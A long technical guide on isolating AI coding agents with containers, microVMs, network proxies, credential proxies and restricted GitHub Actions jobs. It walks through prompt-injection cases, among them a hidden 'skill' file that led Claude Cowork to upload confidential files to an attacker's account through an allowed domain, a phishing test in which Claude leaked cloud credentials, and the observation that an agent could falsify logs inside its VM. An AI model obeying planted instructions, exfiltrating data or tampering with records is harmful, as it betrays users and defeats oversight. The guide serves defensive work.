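Docker's `--privileged` option gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices, and turns off the seccomp filter. Developers often add it to run Docker or another sandbox inside the container. A process in such a container can often take over the host without exploiting any flaw. If the job needs only one extra capability, the developer can add just that one. A virtual machine is safer for jobs that need administrator rights.

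Inner sandboxes are a common reason for this mistake. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap, which has to create namespaces and mount file systems, and an ordinary container blocks some of these operations. The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting makes the inner sandbox work by giving up part of its protection, which is acceptable if the container is strict enough by itself. A developer who relies on the inner sandbox should check that it has started, because Claude Code by default runs commands without it when bubblewrap fails.

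### Flaws in the runtime and the kernel

A well-configured container still depends on the software beneath it. In January 2024, the maintainers of runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-21626. The program had accidentally left a host directory open to new containers, and a malicious image could use it to reach the host's files. Version 1.1.12 fixed the flaw.

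Moore and Zenla find that most container escapes involve a flaw in the kernel. One recent kernel flaw, CVE-2026-31431, lets an ordinary process change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file it is only allowed to read. Containers from the same image can share that copy, so a change in one can affect the others. Red Hat reports that the flaw affected kernels released since 2017 and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2026. The fix is to update the host's kernel. A new container image doesn't help, because the image doesn't contain the kernel.

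Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (July 2026) used this flaw to compare three setups, each running the same coding agent, OpenCode, from the same image. The first was a Kata virtual machine. The second was an ordinary container with OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent sandbox, which combines Landlock, seccomp and a proxy that permits only listed network destinations. The third was OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

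The first attack tried to send the agent's environment variables, which often contain credentials, to a server standing in for the attacker's. The second used the kernel flaw to alter a harmless marker file. To check whether the change had spread, Red Hat started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and read its copy of the file.

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
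|---|---|---|---|
| Send out environment variables | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploit the kernel flaw | Contained | Spread to another container | Contained |

The Kata machine had no network rules, so it let the upload through like any other traffic. OpenShell's limits were all active during the second attack, but the kernel enforces them, and the kernel had failed. Red Hat's earlier article, *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, says an attacker could in principle also use such a flaw to alter OpenShell's own programs, because they share the same kernel.

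Red Hat was testing its own product, which is based on Kata, and recommends combining it with OpenShell. The company chose one attack for each known gap and ran the attack commands directly, without a model, so the results don't show how often an agent would carry out either attack. They do confirm that the two controls stop different attacks. Using a virtual machine also doesn't remove every such risk. Moore and Zenla cite attacks on Kata and Firecracker that work through requests the virtual machine passes to the host's kernel.

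### Speed and the choice of tier

Published start-up times vary partly because they measure different things. Khan timed a complete Docker start at 568 milliseconds on a cloud server and 1,528 milliseconds on a Mac. Creating the namespaces took about 8 of the 568 milliseconds on the server. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured runc by itself, which started a container in about 65 milliseconds.

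Similarly, *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but Moore and Zenla measured about 2.4 seconds to start a container in Firecracker. Their figure includes the virtual machine, its kernel and the container software. Both work for Edera, which makes a competing product. Their abstract also gives 381 milliseconds for Docker, while their comparison gives 570 milliseconds, so the small gap between Docker and gVisor in that comparison means little.

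| Tier | Boundary | Start-up time | Overhead | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host's kernel, with restrictions | 0.57 s on a server, 1.5 s on a Mac (Khan) | About 50 MB idle and 200 MB at peak per agent (*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*) | A developer's own projects, on an up-to-date host |
| gVisor | Separate program that answers most system calls | 0.68 s (Moore and Zenla) | 20–40% slower sequential reads (*Caging the Agents*) | Short jobs for many users, if their tools are compatible |
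| MicroVM | Own kernel, few virtual devices | 1.9 s with Kata, 2.4 s with Firecracker (Moore and Zenla) | 240 µs for a small web request in Firecracker, against 121 µs for a plain process (*Nanvix* (2026)) | Code from strangers; tests that need their own Docker engine |
| Full virtual machine | Own kernel and complete operating system | A full system boot | Memory, disk and updates for a second system (Nagashima) | Long sessions with administrator rights or a desktop |

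A two-second startup delay hardly matters to a developer who runs a test suite every few minutes, so she can choose a sandbox based on risk and compatibility. Installing packages and data often takes longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that shortens installation by starting each container from a saved snapshot that already has most of what the script needs. A team can get much of the same benefit by building the project's dependencies into its image.

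Start-up time matters more to a company that launches thousands of sandboxes. *Nanvix*, which proposes a rival design, replayed recorded cloud traffic with a new sandbox for every request. One server handled up to 4,310 requests per second with plain processes, 43 with Firecracker and fewer than 9 with gVisor. In Moore and Zenla's test, however, gVisor started faster than Firecracker, so such a company should test the options with its own workload before choosing.

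### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Users who can't be expected to judge commands need a stronger boundary. The typical user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, doesn't know what a shell command will delete. Anthropic therefore chose not to rely on approval prompts and ran the first version entirely inside a virtual machine, using the virtualisation built into macOS and Windows.

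The virtual machine contains only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder from the host's disk. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. An agent that goes wrong can still damage the chosen folder, so Cowork offers three levels of access: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. A shortcut inside the permitted folder may point to a file outside it, so the software has to find out where the shortcut leads before it checks whether the path is allowed.

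In the first version of Cowork, the agent's control loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it was allowed to run commands without the sandbox. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond. Anthropic moved the loop to the host, where Claude can help diagnose the failure, and kept code execution in the virtual machine. The version of OpenHands that Rombaut examined has a similar split, with a controller on the host that sends commands to a small server in the container.

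Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, because some need to work with programs on the host and the servers were hard to audit inside it. The virtual machine no longer limits them, so they run like any other software the user installs. Administrators who deploy Cowork have to decide which servers to permit.

Companies that tested Cowork also found that endpoint detection software, which many of them install on every computer to watch for suspicious programs, can't inspect what runs inside the virtual machine from the host. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Nagashima points out that an agent with administrator rights inside a virtual machine can also erase or falsify any record it can write to. A security team that needs reliable records should collect them outside the virtual machine.

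### What agents and developers actually use

Many agents have no built-in isolation. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven agents in July 2026 and found none in five of them: Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw. A sixth, Hermes, can run commands in a container or on a remote machine, but its local mode has no operating-system isolation. Hermes is a large, active project with about 642,000 lines of code, so size and activity don't guarantee a sandbox.

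Rombaut found five agents that run commands in Docker containers: SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus. Most are research systems that repair bugs automatically. No user is waiting for them, and each task can have its own container. Interactive agents more often run in the developer's own shell.

The two studies disagree about some agents. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as having no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues, writing later, list Docker, bubblewrap, gVisor and others as options. For mini-SWE-agent, Rombaut records a separate local process for each command, while Barbaste and colleagues record a choice of containers or bubblewrap. The versions differ, and an optional sandbox can count as present or absent depending on the question. Anyone assessing an agent should check how the installed copy starts its commands rather than rely on a list of supported features.

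There is little evidence about how many developers turn isolation on. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a startup community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech, and treats the results as an informal signal. A third worked in security, so ordinary developers may use sandboxes less. But 26 respondents used Codex, whose sandbox is on by default, so some people may have had one without knowing it.

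Of the 33 people in the survey who had used a sandbox, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 with having to set up their tools again and 7 with sharing files. A developer who runs into these problems is tempted to mount her home directory or switch the sandbox off. Among the people who didn't use a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Better tools might persuade the second group, but the first is likely to use a sandbox only if it is on by default.

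## Controlling network access and credentials

The container that ran `npm test` in the previous section had no network connection. Most jobs need one at some point to download packages with npm, fetch and push commits with git, and let the agent contact its model. Any of these connections can also carry data out of the container.

### What an open connection exposes

If the developer runs the whole agent session in that container with ordinary internet access, the files on her own disk are still protected. But the container holds the source code, any passwords in the project's configuration files and the login the agent uses to contact its model, and a malicious dependency can send all of these to any server. OpenAI warns of this risk when Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, and advises doing so only with trusted repositories. A virtual machine without network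 rules has the same weakness, as Red Hat's test of Kata showed.

Network limits also depend on file limits. Claude Code's `sandbox.filesystem.disabled` setting lifts the file limits but keeps the network ones. Anthropic warns that a command can then write files that widen its own access on a later run, so Claude Code ignores this setting when it comes from a repository.

### From no network to open access

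The strictest option is no network access, which suits a task whose dependencies are already installed. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code runs each session in its own virtual machine, and its strictest network level is called None. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a session at that level can still contact Anthropic's API, GitHub (through a separate proxy) and any connectors the user has enabled. On a laptop, the domain rules for sandboxed commands don't limit Claude Code's built-in WebFetch tool, so someone who wants no outside contact has to check the agent's other tools as well as its shell.

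The next option separates installation from the agent's work. Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted version of Codex, does this in a fixed order, which OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes:

1. Codex creates a container and checks out the repository.
2. It runs the setup script with full internet access. The script can use stored secrets, such as a password for a private package registry.
3. It removes the secrets and applies the agent's network setting, which is off by default.
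4. The agent edits the code and runs the tests.
5. Codex shows the user the agent's answer and the changes to the files.

A hostile test that runs in step 4 has no network connection, and the registry password has been removed by then. Step 2 is the weak point because a package's installation script has both internet access and the secrets. A token that can only download packages limits the damage. Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task, so a key entered as a variable instead of a secret reaches the agent. Setup scripts also shouldn't save a secret in a file, because OpenAI doesn't promise to find such copies. Codex keeps a container's state for up to 12 hours. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that state, so a saved password could turn up in a colleague's task.

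This arrangement is inconvenient when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package. The developer must then either add the package to the setup script and start again, or let the agent contact some domains.

A proxy that permits only named domains is the usual compromise. In Codex on a laptop, it takes two settings:

```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"

[sandbox_workspace_write]
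network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow" }
```

With `network_access` on and the proxy off, commands can connect to anything. With the proxy on and `network_access` off, they can't connect at all. A `deny` rule always overrides an `allow` rule. The rule `*.example.com` covers subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself.

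The cloud services offer these choices for the agent's own work:

| Access | Codex cloud | Claude Code in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off (default) | None, with the exceptions above |
| Named domains | A preset list, the user's own list, or both | Trusted (default) or Custom |
| Any domain | All (unrestricted) | Full |

Open network access is reasonable only when the environment contains nothing worth stealing, for example when it holds only a public repository and no credentials. Even then, a program on the developer's machine may be able to reach databases and internal sites on her company's network. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a GitHub issue with planted instructions to run a script that sends the latest commit message to a stranger's server. With open access, nothing blocks the upload if the model follows those instructions.

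### How a proxy decides on one connection

Suppose the developer has allowed `registry.npmjs.org` in Claude Code's sandbox and the agent runs `npm install`. Anthropic describes the following checks:

1. npm has no direct route to the internet, so it asks a proxy outside the sandbox for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. The proxy compares that name with the lists of denied and allowed domains. It refuses a denied name. For a name on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the user.
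3. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its numeric address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. These include the developer's own machine and the special address where cloud servers offer credentials to the programs running on them.
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes encrypted data in both directions without reading it.

The order matters because looking up a name sends that name to outside servers. A program could hide data in the names it asks for, so the proxy looks up only names that have passed the second check.

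Users can allow a new domain for the session or permanently. In auto mode, the agent attaches a list of domains to a single command, the classifier reviews them together, and the permission ends when the command finishes.

The second check relies on the name that the program supplies. Many websites share servers, and the proxy can't confirm from encrypted traffic that a program is talking to the site it named. Anthropic warns that hostile code could use this to reach a site that isn't on the list. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a related flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filter, involving digital certificates, that could let data leave for unapproved destinations.

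A proxy that decrypts traffic can check the actual request, but every program in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate, and the proxy then handles passwords in readable form. Claude Code has an experimental setting for decryption, but it doesn't filter content. A team that wants filtering has to supply its own proxy and reproduce Claude Code's domain lists and local address check, which don't apply to traffic sent through that proxy.

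### Names whose addresses change

The domain name system (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses. Whoever controls a name can switch its address from a public one to an internal one. DNS rebinding uses this to exploit another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. If a proxy looks up a name once to approve it and again to connect, an attacker can change the address between the two lookups and direct the connection to a service on the developer's machine or company network. Such services often require no password because they are meant only for local users.

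The attacker needs to control a domain name that the rules permit. They have little opportunity to do so if the rules permit only a few exact names belonging to well-run companies, but they can register a new name if the rules permit any public site.

Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to any address that an allowed domain name resolved to. It now refuses the local addresses described above but permits the private ranges that companies use internally, so that allowed intranet sites work. Codex refuses local addresses too, and it refuses private ranges unless the user makes an exception. It also blocks names whose lookup fails or times out. OpenAI describes its check as best-effort because full protection would require the proxy to connect to the same address it had checked. If an attacker may control DNS answers, OpenAI recommends adding lower-level limits, such as a firewall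 that blocks internal addresses for every program.

For a firewall that filters by address, an administrator can turn a list of domain names into addresses, but the list becomes outdated when a service moves. The firewall then blocks the real service or permits an address that now belongs to somebody else. OpenAI supplies a sample firewall for running Codex in a container and advises anyone who relies on it to refresh the addresses as the DNS answers expire.

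### The Cowork leak

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed how an attacker could get files out of Cowork's virtual machine through an approved domain. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a document disguised as a "skill", a file of instructions for a type of task. The document contained hidden text addressed to Claude. When the user asked for an analysis of the folder, Claude followed the hidden text and, without asking the user for approval, uploaded a loan estimate to Anthropic's own file service using the attacker's access key. The attacker could then read the file, which included partial social security numbers, from their own Anthropic account.

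The network rules worked as Anthropic had designed them. Cowork can't function without `api.anthropic.com`, so that domain was on its allowlist. The proxy checked only the destination, not the access key, which determined whose account received the file.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A separate test with a different planted document also succeeded against Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting prompt injection. Neither test shows how often such an attack would work. PromptArmor says the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

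Anthropic later described the leak and its fix. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But a process that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy there.

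Anthropic also observed that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had been reliable across its products, while the allowlist proxy its engineers had written failed. A team building its own proxy should expect to spend much of its testing on it.

### An allowed domain is a set of functions

After treating the allowlist as a filter on destinations, Anthropic concluded that each entry is better understood as granting capabilities. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` had let a program use every function available there, including uploads to any customer's account.

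More familiar entries have the same property. A package registry accepts uploads as well as downloads. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing `github.com` permits access to everything on the site, including users' posts, which may contain instructions planted for an agent. GitLab, which hosts code and runs agents for its customers, adds that an agent that takes over an allowed service can also use that service's own connections.

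Preset allowlists are convenient but very broad. OpenAI's list of common dependencies has about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. The Trusted list in Claude Code's cloud service includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, where any customer can rent storage. These lists stop a dependency that contacts its author's own server, but they do little against an attacker who opens an account with a listed service. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese technology article, reports a similar conclusion from Docker, that blocking everything by default with a long list of exceptions is closer to allowing everything than it looks.

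Before adding a domain, the developer should therefore check whether strangers can open accounts there and whether a program can upload data. If both are possible, a narrower substitute may exist. For example, a company can run a private copy of the npm registry that lets the sandbox download packages but not upload anything.

Some proxies can also allow only certain requests to a service. Codex cloud can limit the agent to request types meant for reading. A sandbox log in NVIDIA's documentation shows a finer rule being applied. The proxy blocked the agent from writing a file to a repository through GitHub's API because the policy for that domain allowed only reads. Such rules prevent most uploads, but data can still leak in the address of a read request.

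The sample configuration that OpenAI (2026) gives for its own staff allows OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's sign-in service and blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text. But `*.openai.com` is also a broad entry, and a team that copies it should consider what an outsider's key could be used for there.

### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

A credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, but git still has to prove to GitHub that the user has permission to push. A credential proxy handles this by adding the credential after the request has left the sandbox. Claude Code's cloud service uses one for git, as Anthropic explains:

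1. The git program in the virtual machine signs in to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy checks this credential and the operation git is requesting. It accepts a push only to the session's current branch.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

A hostile test can find only the limited credential. The branch check matters even when nobody steals a credential, because a user's GitHub token may allow changes to every branch of many repositories. An agent that misunderstands "clean up the PR" can't overwrite the main branch through this proxy. It can still push bad code to its own branch, where a reviewer may catch it before anyone merges it.

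The proxy also blocks GitHub API requests for repositories that aren't attached to the session. Users can undo much of this protection by putting their own GitHub token in the environment settings. Anthropic passes the token into the virtual machine unchanged, and everyone who uses the environment can read it.

Claude Code can do something similar on the developer's own machine by masking a credential. If she masks `NPM_TOKEN`, sandboxed commands see a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token in outgoing requests. This requires the decryption setting, and some details are easy to get wrong:

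- Each masked credential can have a list of hosts that may receive the real value. Without that list, the proxy supplies the value to every allowed domain, so a broad allowlist can expose it.
- A mask can cover only part of a file, which the developer identifies with a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file readable on Linux. Blocking the whole file is safer when the secret might be there in a different form.
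- Programs that use Amazon's cloud sign each request with a secret key instead of sending the key. The developer has to mask both the key and its identifier so that the proxy can recognise the request and sign it again.

Credential proxies can also fail. Docker Sandboxes keeps real keys outside its microVM and adds them through a proxy on the host. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that a change to a third-party agent kit (an add-on that configures an agent) could send keys to new destinations without approval. An attacker wouldn't have needed to escape the microVM, since the proxy would have delivered the key. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected integrations with 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Version 0.55.0 fixed it by restricting each credential to its approved destinations. PCQuest found no confirmation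 of widespread attacks.

### Limits that would have stopped the phishing exercise

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A limit on file access that covered the folder with the Amazon credentials would have stopped the theft, and so would a limit on network access that blocked the upload.

Claude Code's default sandbox settings provide only part of this protection, because they leave the credentials file readable. Claude Code would normally ask before connecting to the unlisted destination, but the employee answering would already have trusted the email. With `strictAllowlist` on, it refuses the connection without asking. The attacker could still get around this by using a storage service on the allowlist, as the Cowork leak shows, so blocking access to the credentials file is more dependable. Masking the credentials would also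 have helped, because the attacker would have received a placeholder.

After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. They added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Anyone investigating a prompt injection should store its text where no agent will read it.

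### Misused rights and the confinement problem

An agent can misuse any permission it needs for its job. If the repository is public, pushing a commit to the session's own branch publishes whatever the commit contains, and the git proxy permits the push. Hiding a credential doesn't prevent its misuse either. Docker Sandboxes lets programs in the sandbox sign in through the host with the developer's SSH key, which git may need for a push. @IT points out that hostile code can't copy the key but can use it while the session runs. Network rules limit which servers the code can sign in to, but on a permitted server it can do anything the key allows.

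In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could use someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program didn't pass the data to anyone else. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program also has legitimate outputs. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, whose amount could encode some of the data. He also identified covert channels, which are channels not intended to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the processor, and another program on the same machine can measure the effect.

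The tests in the running example could leak data through the same kinds of route. Their output goes to the model, their changes go into a commit, and other users of a shared server may be able to see how long they take. Lampson considered total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, and found it impractical. For a coding agent, it would rule out even the connection to the model.

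Covert channels are usually slow, so they threaten small secrets much more than large files. At one bit per second, for example, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, while a 100 MB repository would take about 25 years. Network limits can therefore protect a large codebase reasonably well even if a few narrow channels remain open. A key is safer if it stays outside the sandbox and a proxy adds it only to the requests that need it.

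## Running the agent in a restricted CI job

An agent in a CI job can't read the files on the developer's laptop because its commands run on another machine, but that machine has its own credentials. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a file called a workflow defines the jobs. Each step in a job is either a shell command or an "action", a reusable program that GitHub or someone else has published.

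### Why an ordinary job is a poor sandbox

By default, everything in an Actions job runs in a single trust domain, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*. Any process can read the keys in the job's environment variables and configuration files, and can connect to any server. This suits ordinary automation, because the team has chosen every command in advance and sharing makes jobs simpler and faster. But an agent chooses its commands while the job runs, after reading text that may come from strangers.

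Suppose one step installs the project's packages and the next starts an agent with the key it needs to call its model. Although the workflow gives the key only to the second step, a malicious package can leave a process running after the first step ends. That process can read the key once the agent starts, because both steps run on the same machine under the same user account.

On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue or a pull request. If a workflow starts on either event, a stranger decides when the agent runs and writes part of what it reads. *GitInject* (2026), which presents a framework for test attacks on live GitHub workflows, calls such agents a natural target because they read untrusted content while holding elevated permissions.

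GitHub's hosted runners run each job on a fresh virtual machine, which limits some of the damage. Hostile code can't remain there until the next job, and the machine starts with none of the team's own files or login keys. According to GitHub's security guide, an attacker can't get more information from the machine than the job put there. But the job often puts valuable information there, such as the source code, the job token and any secrets the workflow uses. A process with a write token can also change the repository, and the change remains after GitHub deletes the machine.

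### Settings that limit the job

#### Start events

The event that starts a job affects both who can cause a run and which credentials the job receives. These are GitHub's usual rules for a public repository:

| Event | Who can cause it | Credentials available to the job |
|---|---|---|
| `workflow_dispatch` (a manual start) | People with write access | Secrets, and a job token that may write |
| `push` | People with write access | Secrets, and a job token that may write |
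| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone, though GitHub may hold a newcomer's run for approval | A read-only job token and no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Secrets, and a job token that may write |
| `issues` or `issue_comment` | Anyone | Secrets, and a job token that may write |

A fork is an outsider's own copy of the repository. GitHub provides `pull_request_target` for jobs that need a write token to label or comment on pull requests from forks. A common mistake is to check out the fork's code in such a job and run `npm test`, which gives the outsider's test script access to the token and the secrets. Running the tests under `pull_request` instead fixes this.

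Reading a planted instruction may be enough to make an agent do something harmful, even if it runs none of a stranger's code. To guard against this, a team can require a member to label an issue before the agent starts, but the issue's author may edit it after the member has read it. The requirement also gives no protection if an automation labels every new issue.

A workflow can also run outside text as a command without an agent. If it inserts a pull request's title directly into a shell script, the shell may run part of the title. GitHub recommends passing the title to an action as an argument, or storing it in an environment variable and double-quoting that variable in the script.

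Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that the hold doesn't cover private repositories or the self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server. In the Gheist campaign, attackers used stolen tokens to plant workflows in every repository the tokens could reach, and the security company Wiz saw those workflows run in private repositories without approval.

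GitHub also requires approval for runs triggered by its own coding agent, Copilot, because Copilot can edit workflow files. *Copilot or Coconspirator* reports that this rule originally did not cover workflows that Copilot created but other people triggered. A team should therefore restrict changes to workflow files as well as workflow runs. GitHub's CODEOWNERS feature can require a designated reviewer to approve any change to the `.github/workflows` directory.

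#### Job-token permissions

GitHub recommends giving the job token read access to the repository's contents by default and adding permissions only for the jobs that need them. An agent that proposes a repair needs to read code but doesn't need to push commits, publish packages or close issues.

The job token covers only one repository, so a job that works across several needs another credential. This is often a personal access token, which can carry a large part of its owner's rights. A GitHub App, an identity that an organisation sets up for an automation, can have much narrower permissions. *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* (Smith, 2026) describes updates from October 2026 that give these apps finer permissions and make it easier to move users to tokens that expire.

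#### Secrets

Anyone who can write to a GitHub repository can read all of its secrets by writing a workflow that uses them. Secrets in an "environment", a named group of secrets and rules, are better protected because the team can require a reviewer to approve a job before it gets access to them.

For cloud services, GitHub recommends OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard that gives each run a short-lived credential instead of a stored key. The cloud provider still needs a rule for which runs to trust, and a rule that accepts only a protected branch or environment is safer than one that accepts the whole repository. In the Gheist campaign, workflows on the attackers' branches signed in to Amazon's cloud with the victims' own roles.

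GitHub hides secrets in job logs only where a value appears exactly as stored. Gheist's workflows printed the secrets in another encoding, so the attackers could download the log from GitHub and read them. A tool can also expose a secret by accident if it encodes a password or prints one field of a larger secret. GitHub advises storing each value separately and registering any value derived from it as a secret. If a secret appears in a log, the team has to delete the log and replace the secret.

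#### Hosted or self-hosted runners

Hostile code can stay on a self-hosted runner after the job ends, which using a fresh machine for each job would prevent. It can also read the organisation's files and connect to internal services. GitHub's guide says that organisations should almost never use self-hosted runners for public repositories. It advises caution with private ones too, because anyone who can fork the repository and open a pull request can take over the machine.

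When several repositories share a runner, a hostile job in one may also reach the secrets of another. GitHub lets administrators divide runners into groups and choose which repositories may use each group. Destroying a runner after every job offers limited protection, because GitHub can't guarantee that an ordinary self-hosted runner takes only one job. A "just-in-time" runner takes at most one, but the team has to make sure that the machine it runs on is clean each time.

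#### Caches and artifacts

A cache keeps files, such as downloaded packages, so later jobs can start faster. An artifact is a file that one job saves for another job or a person to download. Both outlast the runner, so they can carry hostile code from a restricted job to one with more permissions.

Jobs with few privileges can write to some caches, as git.cynarski.dev warns, so a privileged job shouldn't trust what it restores from them. For example, a job that publishes the npm package should install its dependencies afresh if an agent's job could have written to the cache. The same source advises treating an artifact from an untrusted job strictly as data. The job that downloads it should never execute it, and should check that extracting the archive can't put files outside the intended directory.

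#### Time limits

GitHub stops a job on a hosted runner after six hours by default. An agent that repeats the same failed repair can waste a lot of money on model requests by then. Setting `timeout-minutes` to slightly more than the longest successful run avoids most of the waste. It also shortens the time that a stolen job token remains valid.

A time limit applies to each job separately. If outsiders can start the workflow, somebody could open a hundred issues and start a hundred jobs. GitHub's `concurrency` setting can restrict a workflow to one run at a time.

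#### Pinned dependencies

A workflow refers to each action by name and version. Anyone who takes over the publisher's repository can move a version tag such as `v4` to different code, and the next job that uses the tag would run that code with access to the job's secrets and token. GitHub recommends using the full commit SHA, which identifies one exact version, and checking that the commit belongs to the action's own repository rather than a fork.

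Since August 2025, administrators have been able to require SHA pinning and block particular actions or versions (GitHub, 2025). Pins become outdated, and Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, sends no vulnerability alerts for actions pinned by SHA, though it can still propose newer versions as pull requests. A pin also freezes only the action's own code, so an action that downloads a program while running may behave differently from one run to the next.

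### A patch from one job, a pull request from another

The agent can propose a repair without permission to write to the repository. In the following workflow for the running example, one job runs the agent and saves its changes as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. A second job, on a fresh machine, turns the patch into a pull request without running the patched code. `FULL_COMMIT_SHA` is a placeholder for the commit hash that pins each action to a version.

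```yaml
name: Agent test repair

on:
  workflow_dispatch:

permissions: {}

jobs:
  repair:
    if: github.ref == 'refs/heads/main'
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
    timeout-minutes: 20
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - name: Run the agent
        env:
          MODEL_API_KEY: ${{ secrets.AGENT_MODEL_KEY }}
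        run: ./ci/run-agent.sh
      - name: Save the changes as a patch
        run: |
          git add --all
          git diff --cached --binary "$GITHUB_SHA" > "$RUNNER_TEMP/agent.patch"
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@FULL_COMMIT_SHA
        with:
          name: agent-patch
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}/agent.patch
          retention-days: 3

  propose:
    needs: repair
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
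    timeout-minutes: 5
    permissions:
      contents: write
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@FULL_COMMIT_SHA
        with:
          name: agent-patch
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}/patch
      - name: Open a pull request
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          BRANCH: agent/${{ github.run_id }}-${{ github.run_attempt }}
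        run: |
          git switch -c "$BRANCH"
          git apply --cached "$RUNNER_TEMP/patch/agent.patch"
          git -c user.name="Test repair" -c user.email="repair@example.com" \
            commit -m "Proposed test repair"
          git push origin "$BRANCH"
          gh pr create --base main --head "$BRANCH" \
            --title "Proposed test repair" \
            --body "An agent wrote this patch. Read it before running it."
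```

#### The `repair` job

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `name` | Labels the workflow, and later a step, in GitHub's interface. |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Only someone with write access can start the workflow. Issues, comments and pull requests can't. |
| `permissions: {}` | The job token has no permissions unless a job asks for them. |
| `if: github.ref == …` | The job runs only for the main branch, so the pull request contains nothing except the agent's changes. |
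| `runs-on` | GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine with Ubuntu Linux. |
| `timeout-minutes: 20` | GitHub stops the job after 20 minutes. |
| `contents: read` | The token can read the repository and do nothing else. |
| `actions/checkout` | Downloads the repository. |
| `persist-credentials: false` | The checkout action doesn't leave the token behind for later git commands. |
| `env: MODEL_API_KEY` | Passes the model key to this step alone. |
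| `run: ./ci/run-agent.sh` | Starts the team's own script, which installs the dependencies and runs the agent in a restricted container. |
| `git add --all` | Includes new and deleted files. |
| `git diff …` | Writes all changes since the starting commit to one file, including images and other binary files. |
| `actions/upload-artifact` | Saves that file under the name `agent-patch` and deletes it after three days. |

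The model key is the weak point of this job. A hostile test may be able to read the key and could write it into the patch. The patch becomes public when the pull request opens. The team should create a key for this workflow alone, with a low spending limit. Better still, the script can keep the key in a proxy outside the agent's container.

This job has to create the patch because the agent has had control of this copy of the repository, and a repository's settings can make git run other programs. If `git diff` starts one of those programs, the token available to that program is read-only.

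#### The `propose` job

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `needs: repair` | The job starts only after `repair` succeeds. |
| `runs-on`, `timeout-minutes: 5` | The job gets its own fresh machine for up to five minutes. |
| `contents: write`, `pull-requests: write` | The token can push a branch and open a pull request. |
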